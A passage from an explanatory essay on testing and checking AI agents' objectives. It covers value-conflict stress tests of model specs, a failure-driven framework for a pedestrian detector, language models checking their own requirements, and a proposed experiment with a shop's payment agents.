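2. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that no answer could serve fully on both values. It then wrote two more versions in which the user leaned strongly toward one of the values.
3. After filtering, more than 410,000 cases remained, and the researchers picked out a varied set of 300,000.
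4. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and Claude 4 Opus rated how far each answer favored each value, from 0 to 6.
5. The spread of these ratings measured how much the models disagreed.

In one case, a user about to present to the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. A model has to choose between following the instruction and protecting the business.

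At least two models differed clearly in more than 220,000 cases, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. Models from different companies are trained differently, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a document is faulty. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged each answer by majority vote. An answer failed if it broke the spec or if the judges found its compliance unclear.

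| Cases | At least one of the five answers failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 24% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the five models | 82% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most interesting because if five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could comply. In such cases, the researchers found ambiguous passages and principles that directly contradicted each other. Some of these failures could also come from training that the five models share, so a person has to read each case. The judges can't settle this either, because any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time.

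A case in which every answer fails is similar to a boundary condition. This test covers five answers, whereas software that checks formulas covers every course of events in the model. But the test works on ordinary text, so nobody has to write formulas or record domain properties first.

But this method finds only the problems that its test cases expose. The 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, and the sample covered less than 3% of them. Each case pits two values against each other, so the method would find conflicts among three values only by chance. It also misses bad choices that all the models make, because it relies on disagreement between them.

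The shop could give several models the payments agent's instructions and a few hundred invented claims. If some models pay a valid claim on a flagged account and others hold it, the instructions don't make clear which to do. If all of them hold it, the models agree but the customer still gets no refund, so the owner should also count how often each goal fails.

Running these tests in a copy of the shop's real payment system would be better, because a payment rejected by a frozen account would reveal the unrecorded fact. A purely written test would reveal it only if the person or model that wrote the case already knew it.

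### Starting from failures

*From Failure to Alignment* presents a framework, REAL, that connects such tests to a goal model. In its example, a simulated car brakes when an image-recognition model, not a language model, detects a pedestrian. The modeler writes down the goals and the conditions that can vary, such as the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. A search program then looks for combinations of these conditions in which the car fails. People discard the unrealistic combinations, group the remaining failures into obstacles, change the system and measure again.

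The detector consistently missed children, and the researchers tried several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detector | 17% more accurate but 28% slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Training on 1,000 more examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Training on 50 examples of failures | Hardly any improvement |
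| Gentle braking at 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 in 25 runs |

These figures measure what a working system did, so they are more informative than scores for the wording of requirements. But the experiment had no control group of engineers working on the same failures without a goal model, and most engineers would probably have thought of adding more pictures of children. No real stakeholders took part, and the researchers grouped the failures by hand.

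The method would be easy to adapt for the shop. Four sizes of claim, seven days of the week, flagged and unflagged accounts, and three levels of photo quality make only 168 combinations, so the owner could run all of them without a search program.

### When the checker shares the writer's errors

In QUARE and ArgRE, the same language model writes the requirements and checks them for conflicts. If it assumes that refunds go straight to customers' cards, it will leave the customer's account out of the goal model, and its check will miss the omission. People from the same company can share a wrong assumption too, but one of them may have set up the payment system and know where refunds go.

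A related problem may have affected the ratings of QUARE. The language model judge gave larger differences than people did. Cheng and colleagues think this is because it responded to numerical limits and references to standards, which QUARE adds more often, but a requirement can include both without being what anyone wants.

Using a different model as the checker may help. In the study by Arnaudo and colleagues, criticism from Llama raised GPT-4's recall for low-level goals from 0.38 to 0.51, with almost no loss of precision. But they did not try GPT-4 as its own critic, so the improvement may have come from reviewing the goals a second time, not from using a different model.

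An organization can use a solver, rather than another language model, to check the logic of a goal model. A language model translates the goals into formulas, and a solver like the one in FAUST looks for gaps in the refinement. The solver doesn't rely on the language model's assumptions about refunds, but it can't check whether the translation is right. If the language model writes "eventually" instead of "within 24 hours", the solver will approve a refinement of the wrong goal.

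The owner can catch this error without reading formulas by having the solver generate examples of what the goals permit. If one example is a customer who submits a valid claim on Monday and gets the money four months later, the owner will see that something is wrong. Checking examples takes less time than writing the goal model. QUARE needs about 55 seconds per project, and an owner who spent five minutes on each of its 35 requirements would take about three hours. The owner can't hand this check to the language model, because only the owner can say what the shop's goals should be.

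### Testing objectives on working agents

The studies of the four programs that write goal models, including QUARE and ArgRE, evaluated only the text and the links between goals, not how working agents behaved when given those goals. Zhang and colleagues measured how models behaved but started from existing rules, and REAL tested a pedestrian detector. These studies therefore can't show whether agents with objectives from a goal model serve an organization better than agents with ordinary role descriptions.

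The shop could test this with simulated customers and a simulated bank. It would need three sets of instructions for its four agents:

- the owner's original role descriptions
- instructions derived from a goal model
- role descriptions that somebody has improved without a goal model, in the same number of hours and to about the same length

Without the third set, the shop couldn't tell whether the goal model had helped or whether any careful rewriting would have done as well. All three teams of agents would run on the same language model and handle the same claims. The shop would count late refunds, payments to fraudsters and customers who got wrong information. The claims should include weekend cases, flagged accounts and bank failures. The people who write the instructions shouldn't see the claims beforehand.

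If the goal model cut the share of late refunds from 5% to 2%, an experiment with about 600 valid claims per team would detect the difference about four times out of five. At 25 cents per claim, the support and fraud agents would cost $150 per team, and the other two agents would add to that. Paying people to write the instructions would probably cost more.
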